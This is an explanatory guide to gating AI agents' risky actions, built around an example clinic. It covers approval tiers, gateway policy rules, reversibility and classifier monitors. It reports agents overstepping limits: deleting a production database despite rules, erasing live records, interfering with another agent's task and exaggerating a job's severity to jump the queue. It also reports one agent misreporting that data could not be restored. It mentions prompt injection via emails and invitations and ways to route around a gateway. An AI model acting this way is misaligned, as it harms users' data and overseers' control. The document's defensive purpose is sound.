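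### Why one command can belong in several tiers

Four of the clinic agent's commands show which details can change the tier.

| Command | Lower tier | Higher tier | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | A draft the agent wrote a minute ago | A patient's record | The target |
| Send an email | To a test inbox | To an outsider from the director's account | The sender and recipient |
| Cancel an appointment | One that is six weeks away | One that starts in an hour | The time left to fix it |
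| Pay £1,500 | To a regular supplier | To a bank account nobody has used before | The recipient |

Bahidika places email in tier 1 for a test environment and tier 3 for an executive's account. At PocketOS, deleting a storage volume would have been minor if the volume had held only test data. A rule therefore has to check what a call will affect rather than rely on the agent's description, which may be wrong.

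Each extra detail makes the grades more accurate but the rules harder to maintain. Huang and Zhou warn that overly coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier itself a burden. A small clinic could probably keep 20 rules up to date but not 500.

### When is approval worth its cost?

Words like "medium" and "hard to reverse" leave room for argument about where one tier ends and the next begins. A simple model can make the choice explicit. It is illustrative, and nobody has tested it on a real agent. Approval is worth requiring when

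p × d × L × (1 − r) > c

where

- p is the chance that the action is wrong,
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error,
- L is the loss if nobody undoes it,
- r is the share of the loss that people would recover anyway, and
- c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Without a review, the clinic loses an average of p × L × (1 − r) per action that nobody recovers. L × (1 − r) is the severity in Nagaraj and Lee's formula. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors saves that share of the losses, so the review pays for itself if d × p × L × (1 − r) is larger than c.

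All the numbers below are invented. They describe six actions of the clinic's agent.

| Action | p | d | L | r | Average saving | c | Require approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an appointment time to a receptionist | 1% | 50% | £5 | 80% | £0.005 | £0.50 | No |
| Move an appointment | 3% | 70% | £40 | 75% | £0.21 | £0.50 | No |
| Order £300 of supplies with free cancellation | 5% | 80% | £300 | 90% | £1.20 | £1.50 | No |
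| Delete a patient's record | 0.5% | 70% | £20,000 | 90% | £7.00 | £3.00 | Yes |
| Pay £1,500 to a new bank account | 2% | 60% | £1,500 | 30% | £12.60 | £2.00 | Yes |
| Email a test result to a patient | 1% | 80% | £2,000 | 0% | £16.00 | £1.00 | Yes |

In this example, reviewing the agent's email of a test result prevents more than twice as much harm as reviewing its deletion of a record, even though the deletion risks ten times as much harm. This is because the agent makes fewer errors with deletions, and the clinic can restore the record from a backup but can't recall the email.

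The supplies order shows the effect of time. While the clinic can still cancel for free, a review would save £1.20, just below the threshold for approval. If the supplier did not allow cancellation and the clinic could recover only 20% of the cost, a review would save £9.60, and the order would need approval.

The formula compares approval with doing nothing, but notification can be better than either. Notification raises r, the recoverable share, because people fix more mistakes when they hear about them early. Suppose a message to the receptionist costs 5p of attention and raises r for a moved appointment from 75% to 90%. The message saves an average of 18p (3% × £40 × 15%), so moving an appointment belongs in tier 2, even though approval would cost more than it saves.

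Some of the inputs are hard to estimate. With the table's other numbers, having a reviewer approve deletions is worthwhile unless the agent's error rate is below about 0.2%. By the rule of three, the clinic would need about 1,400 deletions without an error to show that the rate is that low. The reviewer's catch rate is just as hard to measure, and it may fall as requests pile up.

More data would not settle the price of a privacy breach. The table prices a misdirected test result at £2,000, but a patient whose employer learns of an illness might put it far higher. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed record into money, and that choosing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. They set separate limits for financial loss, exposed data and breaches of the rules, so that savings on one cannot offset damage on another. A clinic could do the same by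 requiring approval for any disclosure of health data, whatever the formula gives.

The model also treats its terms as independent, which is wrong when someone attacks the agent. An attacker who hides instructions in an email makes a wrong action more likely, picks a target where the loss is large and may delay discovery of the action, so p and L rise while r falls. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, multiplying the average values gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks affected only 3% of sessions but caused 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Their parameters are invented too, but the underestimate is a good reason to set approval thresholds lower than the formula suggests.

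### Losses too rare and too large to average

Suppose the clinic's agent also runs routine maintenance scripts on the patient database. One run in ten million would erase every record and every backup, at a cost of £5 million. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would save an average of 35p per run. A review costs £3, so under the formula, the agent can run the scripts unsupervised.

That answer is hard to trust. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the saving would be £35 and the answer would change. Confirming the lower rate would take about 30 million runs without an error. Averages also suit losses that a business can survive and spread over many transactions, but a clinic that has lost all its records may have to close, and its savings on reviews would not be enough to reopen it.

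Nagaraj and Lee therefore use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, instead of the average across all sessions. In their example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions under the worst attack they consider. Even if every other session in that worst 1% cost nothing, the average loss there would be nearly $30,000, while the firm in the example accepts no more than $2,500.

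They prove that no amount of review or ability to undo can bring the loss under that limit, and that the firm has to prevent the agent from taking the action. The firm can deny the agent permission, or send such actions through a separate process in which a person authorises and carries them out.

The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action. This is reasonable for monitoring that checks actions after they happen, but a gate that holds an action until somebody approves it can stop it. In another simulation in the same paper, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, and catastrophes became rarer. Review alone still left about 6.6 catastrophes per 10,000 sessions, or roughly 660 a year for a firm that runs a million sessions a year.

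The argument for a ban therefore doesn't depend on the assumption. It only requires that reviewers miss some errors and that agents act often enough for the missed errors to add up. The argument is even stronger when many organisations use the same model, because one fault can affect all of them at once.

Entering a huge loss in the approval formula is weaker than a ban, which applies whatever the estimated error rate. A small enough p outweighs any finite L, so the formula would still allow the action if someone estimated p optimistically.

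Bans also have a drawback, which is a reason to keep the list short. Staff must do the banned work themselves, and they will sometimes make mistakes. The clinic might ban its agent from erasing backups, exporting the whole patient database and changing its own permissions, and use the approval formula for most other actions. The maintenance scripts could then run without review, as long as their account has no access to the backups. Hospitals use the same kind of limit when they keep concentrated potassium chloride off their wards.

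## How can the tiers be enforced outside the model?

The clinic could write its tiers into the agent's instructions, which is easy and works much of the time, but the agent may not follow them. PocketOS had written rules against unrequested destructive commands, and its agent deleted the database anyway. Tests on other agents show that this was not an isolated case.

### Why written instructions are not enough

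AuthorizationBench is a set of 286 test tasks that measures how often agents do things their user did not authorise. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built it from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, varying the settings, pressures and consequences. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. In one run of this task, the agent found the right fix but also posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

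The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three different harnesses. The agent did something outside the user's authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Reasoning effort made little difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as they did overall.

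In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A filter that looks only for attacks would therefore miss much of the overstepping.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. Asking may not have caused it, though, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they are less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also refused every improper proposal, whereas real users sometimes approve proposals without reading them.

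The tasks come from known failures, and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so these figures do not measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. The setup is a good test of instructions alone, because nothing else stopped the agents.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a job in a way the user did not expect. In 4.2% of these, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have carried on. Another 7.5% involved work beyond the task, and 13.0% involved an agent that ignored an explicit instruction. These shares reflect what people post about rather than how often each problem occurs, and users may not bother to post about a needless question.

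The researchers also surveyed 73 frequent users, who rated the severity of needless questions at 1.93 out of 5 on average. They rated failing to ask as severe and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, but the ratings suggest that a gate should lean towards asking. Users who had experienced a failure most often responded by changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term remedies.

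Written rules seem to affect what an agent says more than what it does. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 71 tasks in mock versions of two workplace systems. It compared agents with no rules, with six written rules on handling data, and with the same rules plus a software check between the agent and its tools.

| Share of runs in which… | No rules | Written rules | Written rules and software check |
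|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The agent did what the task asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did the allowed work with no breach | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With written rules alone, agents revealed far fewer protected values in their answers, but they read almost as much protected data as before and still made forbidden changes. The software check stopped every forbidden change but reduced the share of tasks completed, partly because some tasks required things the rules forbade. The researchers chose tasks that would trigger the rules, so the drop does not measure how often such a check would block ordinary work. They work for Redpanda, a software company that runs its own version of the system. The experiment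 used no live services.

### Every call has to pass the check

A policy enforcement point is the software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that instructions cannot replace it, because a model follows them only with some probability and leaves no record of a decision. Training a model to stay within its authority still helps, since fewer unauthorized calls then reach the enforcement point.

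The check works only if every call must pass through it, a principle security engineers call complete mediation. Permission at the start of a task is not enough, because nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make. The check also has to come before the action. When Millstone and colleagues had a second model review the agent's answers, 58.6% of runs still exposed data or made a forbidden change, because the tools had already run before the reviewer read anything.

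Limiting which tools the agent has is a cruder control. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes this from deciding whether the agent may make a particular call. The clinic's agent needs a delete tool to clear its own drafts, so limiting its tools cannot alone protect patients' records. The paper also warns that no part of the rules may come from the model's output. If the agent could add "the manager approved this" to its own call, an attacker could use an email to get it to add those words.

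### Where the check sits

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for the check. Three of them are enough to show the trade-off.

| Place | Information it usually has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The user's request, the earlier steps and the source of the data in the call | Calls that take another route never reach it |
| A gateway between the agent and the services | The agent's identity, the tool, the target and the details of the call | It may lack the user's request, and a direct call to the service avoids it |
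| The service that owns the data | The credential, the operation and the current state of the target | It often has no information about the person or task behind the call |

In their example, someone asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address, and the agent tries to send them. A check in the agent's program can refuse because it has a record that the instruction came from an invitation, not from the user. A gateway in front of the email service receives only a valid credential and an outside recipient, so without more information it must either block all outside email or let this one through. But if another agent sends the email by a different route, only a check at the email service is certain to apply.

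A check near the model can make better decisions, but a check near the data is harder to bypass. At PocketOS, the agent sent its command straight to Railway with a working token, so Railway's interface was the last place that could have stopped it. The clinic would want at least two checks, such as a gateway that applies the tiers and a database that blocks anything the agent's account isn't permitted to do.

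### Credentials that cannot do the damage

The simplest way to enforce a tier is to give the agent a credential that doesn't permit actions above that tier. The clinic could set up a database account that can read appointments and write drafts but cannot delete records or open backups. The limit then holds even if someone tricks the agent or the gateway has a fault.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent had no such limit. A customer had repeatedly told the agent not to change the code. The agent had one credential for both the development and live systems, and it ran a command that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies.

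A safer design keeps the credential away from the agent. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the agent sends its request to the gateway, which alone holds the credential for the service. The agent has no credential to leak or reuse, unless someone has left another one within its reach, as happened at PocketOS.

Credentials can also start with narrow permissions and expire. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a procedure for giving an agent limited permissions and adding more only when an operation needs them. But Surapani and colleagues point out that credentials expire after a set time, even if the task ends sooner. If the receptionist cancels a job after ten minutes, a credential that lasts an hour still works for another fifty minutes.

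A credential usually lists operations such as "delete record", so it cannot distinguish a duplicate from the only copy of a patient's history. Making that distinction requires a rule that checks the details of each call.

### Rules in code, with refusal as the default

A policy engine is a program that compares each call with written rules. Cedar, a language for such rules, describes a call by who is acting, what the action is, what it affects and the circumstances. The same inputs always give the same decision, so the clinic can test a rule before relying on it.

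The clinic also has to control who can loosen the rules. In Millstone and colleagues' two-layer system, the owner of the data sets limits on what any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can only narrow those limits. For example, the clinic's software supplier could stop the agent from cancelling appointments but could not let it delete records.

The safe default is to deny any call that no rule matches, because a tool that nobody has graded could do anything. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) denies such calls by default, and Waghmare and Sufi put every unrecognised call in the strictest of their five classes.

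A tool's own label is a poor substitute for a grade. MCP lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but includes a warning that users should not trust the label unless they trust its source. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels of 481 tools with their own ratings, and 118 differed. Relying on the labels would have let 20 tools run without an approval that the ratings required, and would have required approval for 41 tools that did not need it under the ratings. The ratings are not a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones.

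Rules that relax the default should describe exactly what they allow. A rule that permits any database command without the word "delete" would still allow many commands that destroy data. Even a command that starts with SELECT, which normally only reads, can call a function that changes something.

The check itself can also break down. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, recommends refusing every call when that happens, even though this will sometimes block legitimate work. To test the design, Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and sent 280 attacks straight to the check. The check blocked all of them in its strictest configuration and 98.9% in its default one, where about three got through. Fokou both built and tested the system, so attackers with new ideas might do better.

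Staff still need a way to act when the check is down or wrongly refuses something urgent. UT Austin recommends a "break-glass" procedure with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards. Emergency phone orders for Schedule II drugs similarly let treatment start before the usual paperwork.

### Approval for one exact action

If the practice manager approves "clean up the duplicate records", the agent still decides which records to delete, so the manager has approved a goal without seeing what it will involve.

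UT Austin's method avoids this by preparing the exact action before asking for approval. The request shows the target, the contents, the recipients and the conditions that must hold. The software also computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those details changes. The approval contains the digest, the approver's identity, a single-use number and an expiry time 15 minutes later. Just before acting, the software checks everything again, and if anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.

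An electronic prescription for oxycodone has a similar safeguard, since any later change to the required details cancels it. The agent's approval also lapses if the relevant facts change. Suppose the manager approves an email to the 30 patients with appointments tomorrow, and another patient books an appointment for tomorrow before it goes out. The manager has not approved sending it to 31 people, so the software has to ask again.

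*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for bank transfers and other high-risk actions. If two programs use the same approval at the same moment, the money could go out twice. In each of 100 trials, the researchers made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one succeeded. The trials ran on a small demonstration program, so they show that single-use approval is feasible but not that a real payment system would be secure.

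Unanswered requests also need a time limit. Fokou's system treats silence as a refusal after 300 seconds by default. A clinic whose manager spends most of the day with patients would need a longer limit, or the agent would get very little done.

### How the gateway refuses a deletion

Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's agent to tidy up duplicate records. Under the clinic's tiers, deleting a patient's record needs approval. The two rules below, written in Cedar, are the clinic's only rules on deletion.

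```
// The agent may delete a draft that it wrote itself.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"clinic-office",
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource is Draft
) when { resource.author == principal };

// It may delete a patient's record only with a valid approval.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"clinic-office",
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource is PatientRecord
) when { context.approvalValid };
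```

The agent cannot set `approvalValid` itself. The gateway works it out by checking the approval's digest, expiry time and single-use number.

1. The agent finds two records under the same name and concludes that the older one, number 4417, is a duplicate.
2. It makes a tool call to delete record 4417. The agent has no database password, so the call can only go to the gateway.
3. The gateway adds the agent's identity from its own login data, ignoring anything the agent wrote about itself. It then looks up number 4417 and finds that it is a patient's record.
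4. The rule for drafts does not apply. The rule for patients' records does, but nobody has approved this deletion, so `approvalValid` is false. No rule permits the call, and the gateway refuses it.
5. The database receives nothing. The agent gets a short refusal, the practice manager gets a request that shows both records, and the gateway logs the decision.

The manager might notice that the two records have different dates of birth and belong to different people. If they are duplicates, the manager can approve deleting record 4417 in its current state. If a doctor adds a note to the record five minutes later, the digest will no longer match and the gateway will block the deletion again.

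An agent that cannot delete a record might instead replace every field with a blank, which destroys the record through an edit. Refusal by default prevents this as long as no rule permits edits, but a broad rule for edits, if the clinic later added one, would allow it. A safer rule would list the fields the agent may change. The agent might also find a staff password in a file and use it to access the database directly, bypassing the gateway, so the clinic has to keep such passwords out of the agent's reach.

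### How engineering can make an action reversible

The clinic can put deletions in a lower tier because it moves deleted records to a holding folder. This is an example of soft deletion, one of several techniques that make actions easier to undo.

| Technique | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes an email, and a person sends it | The person sends it without reading it |
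| Delayed sending | Software holds the email for ten minutes | Nobody looks in those ten minutes |
| Soft deletion | Software hides the record and erases it after 90 days | Nobody misses the record until day 91 |
| Snapshot | Software copies the data before the agent changes it | Restoring the copy erases later work |
| Compensating transaction | A second action offsets the first, such as a refund after a payment | The second action leaves costs or traces behind |

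A tool has to take a snapshot before it acts, because a deletion destroys the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore proposes building every tool in three parts. For a database deletion, the "prepare" step copies the database's structure and contents, the "execute" step deletes the database, and the "reverse" step can restore it from the copy. The software discards the copy once the agent's session is final, after which the deletion can't be undone.

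Waghmare and Sufi add that software should confirm the copy before the action goes ahead. If the copying fails, the action returns to its stricter class. Otherwise, a full disk could make a reversible edit permanent without anybody noticing.

Compensating transactions come from database engineering, where programmers divide a long process into steps and pair each step with one that offsets it. Suppose the clinic's agent books a room, orders equipment and invites a patient to an appointment, and the supplier then cancels the order. The agent can release the room and apologize to the patient, but the patient has already read the invitation and may have arranged time off work.

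*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a later step could offset them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It acknowledges that rollback is the part of its design that goes furthest beyond the systems companies now run.

These techniques may not avoid many approval requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of runs that contained no attack, automatic snapshots would have removed only one of the 1,904 pauses. Across all runs, including those with attacks, agents added text to a file 59 times, and only 15 of those additions met the conditions for a private snapshot. An agent that mostly edits private files would benefit more. At the clinic, many actions that need approval send information or money to someone else, which a snapshot cannot reverse.

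### Where undo fails

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a disclosure, such as an email to an outside recipient, so Waghmare and Sufi's scheme never lowers a disclosure's class, whatever backups exist. *CoAgent* marks emails and payments as unrecoverable. When several agents are working at once, it holds these actions until every agent ahead in the queue has finished, so a conflict with those agents' work cannot require undoing an email or payment that has already gone out. This does not prevent other mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong patient.

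Backups are no use if the agent can erase them too, as happened at PocketOS. The clinic should keep its backups under a separate account that the agent cannot use. In Fokou's design, the program that takes the snapshots runs separately from the agent, which cannot access the snapshot files.

An undo can also appear to work when it has not. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table, and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the new row. Software that only compared the database before the table was created and after it was deleted would have reported a perfect recovery.

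The agent can't be relied on to say whether data can be recovered. After the Replit deletion, the agent told the customer that nobody could roll it back, but restoring the data worked. Staff should know how to restore the clinic's data themselves and practise doing it.

People also need to see what an undo will not reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that shows which steps the software can reverse and marks those it cannot. Without those marks, a single "undo" button for a task that included three edits and a payment would falsely reassure people that the payment could be reversed too.

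### Permission to act on someone else's task

An action can pass every check described so far and still be another agent's job. Suppose the clinic has one agent for reception and another for billing, and both have permission to move appointments. Moving an appointment is in tier 2 whichever agent does it, so checking the tier would not reveal that the billing agent was moving an appointment the reception agent was arranging.

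*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studied the gap between what an agent has permission to do and what it has been assigned to do. Two copies of the same model each had to finish a software release on a shared system before a deadline. Each had a written assignment covering only its own release, but its account could also cancel or restart the other's. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for a reward, whether each agent's list of options included the other's jobs, and whether the list described the effect of interfering.

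No agent interfered when the list left out the other agent's jobs, even though they still had the tool to do so. When the agents competed and the list included both the jobs and the effect, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs. They mostly cited harm or fairness, and less often the assignment, so they might behave differently when interfering looks harmless.

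Kanchi designed the situation so that agents benefited from interfering, so these rates do not predict what agents do in ordinary offices. But they are a reason to take the simple precaution of not giving an agent options to act on other agents' work.

Ordinary credentials do not solve the problem. In the three set-ups that Surapani and colleagues examined, programs passed each other credentials that did not include the task. A policy rule can fill the gap if the clinic keeps a list of which agent is handling which job. The rule for moving appointments would then need one more condition:

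```
resource.assignedTo == principal
```

Kanchi tested a check of this kind in a second simulation, in which two agents handled security incidents and both had enough time to finish. The check blocked every attempt to act on the other agent's incident, but this was guaranteed because it used the study's own definition of interference. The more useful result is that no run with either model had a missed deadline when the check was in place. Without it, interference made the other agent miss its deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2.

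This works only if the list of assignments is accurate. Kanchi notes that assignments can change hourly while permissions change slowly, and the experiment used a fixed, unambiguous list. At the clinic, someone would have to update the list whenever a job was reassigned, or the check would block the agent that now has the job.

Some agents also moved their own incident up the queue by exaggerating its severity. The check allowed this because each agent was acting on its own work. When Kanchi replaced the check with a second model that reviewed each call, one agent missed its deadline because the other had exaggerated. The clinic's reception agent could do the same by marking its own patient as urgent to get an earlier slot. The tier and the assignment would both be correct, so to catch this the clinic would need to compare the claim with something the agent does not control, such as a nurse's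 assessment.

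## Who should approve the risky actions, a person or another model?

The clinic's gateway needs the practice manager's approval before it deletes a patient's record. That protects the record only if the manager reads the request and would notice a mistake in it. Hospitals have long asked busy clinicians to confirm risky prescriptions, using software that warns them about dangerous drug combinations, doses and allergies. Makers of AI agents have recently begun using a second model to approve risky actions.

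### How often do clinicians override drug-safety alerts?

When a clinician orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may display an alert. The clinician can then change the order or override the alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the average for drug interaction alerts at 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

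An override is often the right decision. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, and clinicians most often said they overrode an alert because they would monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before. In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, pharmacists and doctors who reviewed the overrides later judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

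| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

The range from 0% to 95% probably reflects differences between the studies as much as differences between the clinicians. Judges within a study agreed closely, but each study had its own criteria for an appropriate override, and the hospitals used different alerts. There is also little evidence on harm, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues included measured patient outcomes.

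*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed prescribers' overrides of software alerts. Between 2019 and 2021, the software produced 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. The pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about one for every 40 overrides reviewed. Nearly half of all the alerts were about one combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

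If most alerts are false alarms, overriding them is usually correct, and a clinician who does it all day gets into the habit. That habit may carry over to the rare alert that matters. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

### Does sorting alerts by severity help?

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked orders that triggered the most severe ones, while the other displayed all alerts alike. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

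Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other, but a hard stop leaves them little choice. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because clinicians could still override them. They complied with 29% of these at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so tiering might not explain the whole gap.

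Simply showing fewer alerts has worked less well. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its intermediate drug-interaction alerts and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, while the share of those orders that clinicians withdrew rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. The hospital had hoped people would pay more attention to its other alerts, but among orders with a single alert, acceptance stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

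Even the small overall rise may not reflect better attention. The hospital could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in its earlier data, and clinicians may always have taken the severe ones more seriously. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of interaction alerts, and that the rate stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

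Bayview's alerts were also poorly designed. They all used the same font and colour, they appeared only when the clinician tried to sign a batch of orders, and the clinician had to click "Details" to see exactly which drugs interacted. Someone who has learned to ignore alerts like these has little reason to start reading them just because there are fewer.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar problem. In its manual mode it asks the user before most commands and edits, and users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier, which here is a second language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. In the March version, each tool call went through these steps:

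1. The software allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, and any action that the user's own narrow rules permit. It suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because dangerous commands could use them to skip the later steps.
2. It allows the agent to create and edit files inside the project folder. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of these files, so they can review the edits afterwards.
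3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a one-word answer on whether to block, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If that answer is yes, the classifier considers the same call again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands the decision to the user.

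The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because the agent could write that the user had already approved a deletion, and the classifier might then allow it. The software also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, but this made it worse at catching actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design omits some useful context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

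### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. It measured the false-negative rate on 52 real actions where an agent overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
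| First answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. A 17% miss rate means the classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore excludes any overreach that nobody noticed, so the classifier may do worse on subtle cases.

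In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that the 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

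### Do people review carefully?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of this question. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation of coding work but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the company recorded the answer.

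The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%), which suggests that having a tired reviewer also check every command the classifier allows would add almost nothing.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but some of it could be because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

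A staged environment with one planted command is a good test of whether people read routine requests at all, because the danger was obvious enough that anyone who read the text had a fair chance of spotting it. But the testers had no project of their own to lose, and a programmer guarding a live customer database might read more carefully. The study also measured only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% is therefore impressive only if the false-positive rate is also low, and the published rate of 0.4% comes from an earlier version of the classifier, tested on different calls.

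The day after Anthropic published the results, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Usage records fit the idea that people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. But users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. It does suggest that people read plans, which arrive less often and describe the work in terms they care about.

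Many users also switch off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began that way. Without a classifier, these users would realistically have no review, so even an imperfect classifier is a large improvement.

### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

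These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose the systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 sessions in manual mode and 3,000 of every 100,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. The real flagging rates could equally make auto mode look better than it does in the published comparison.

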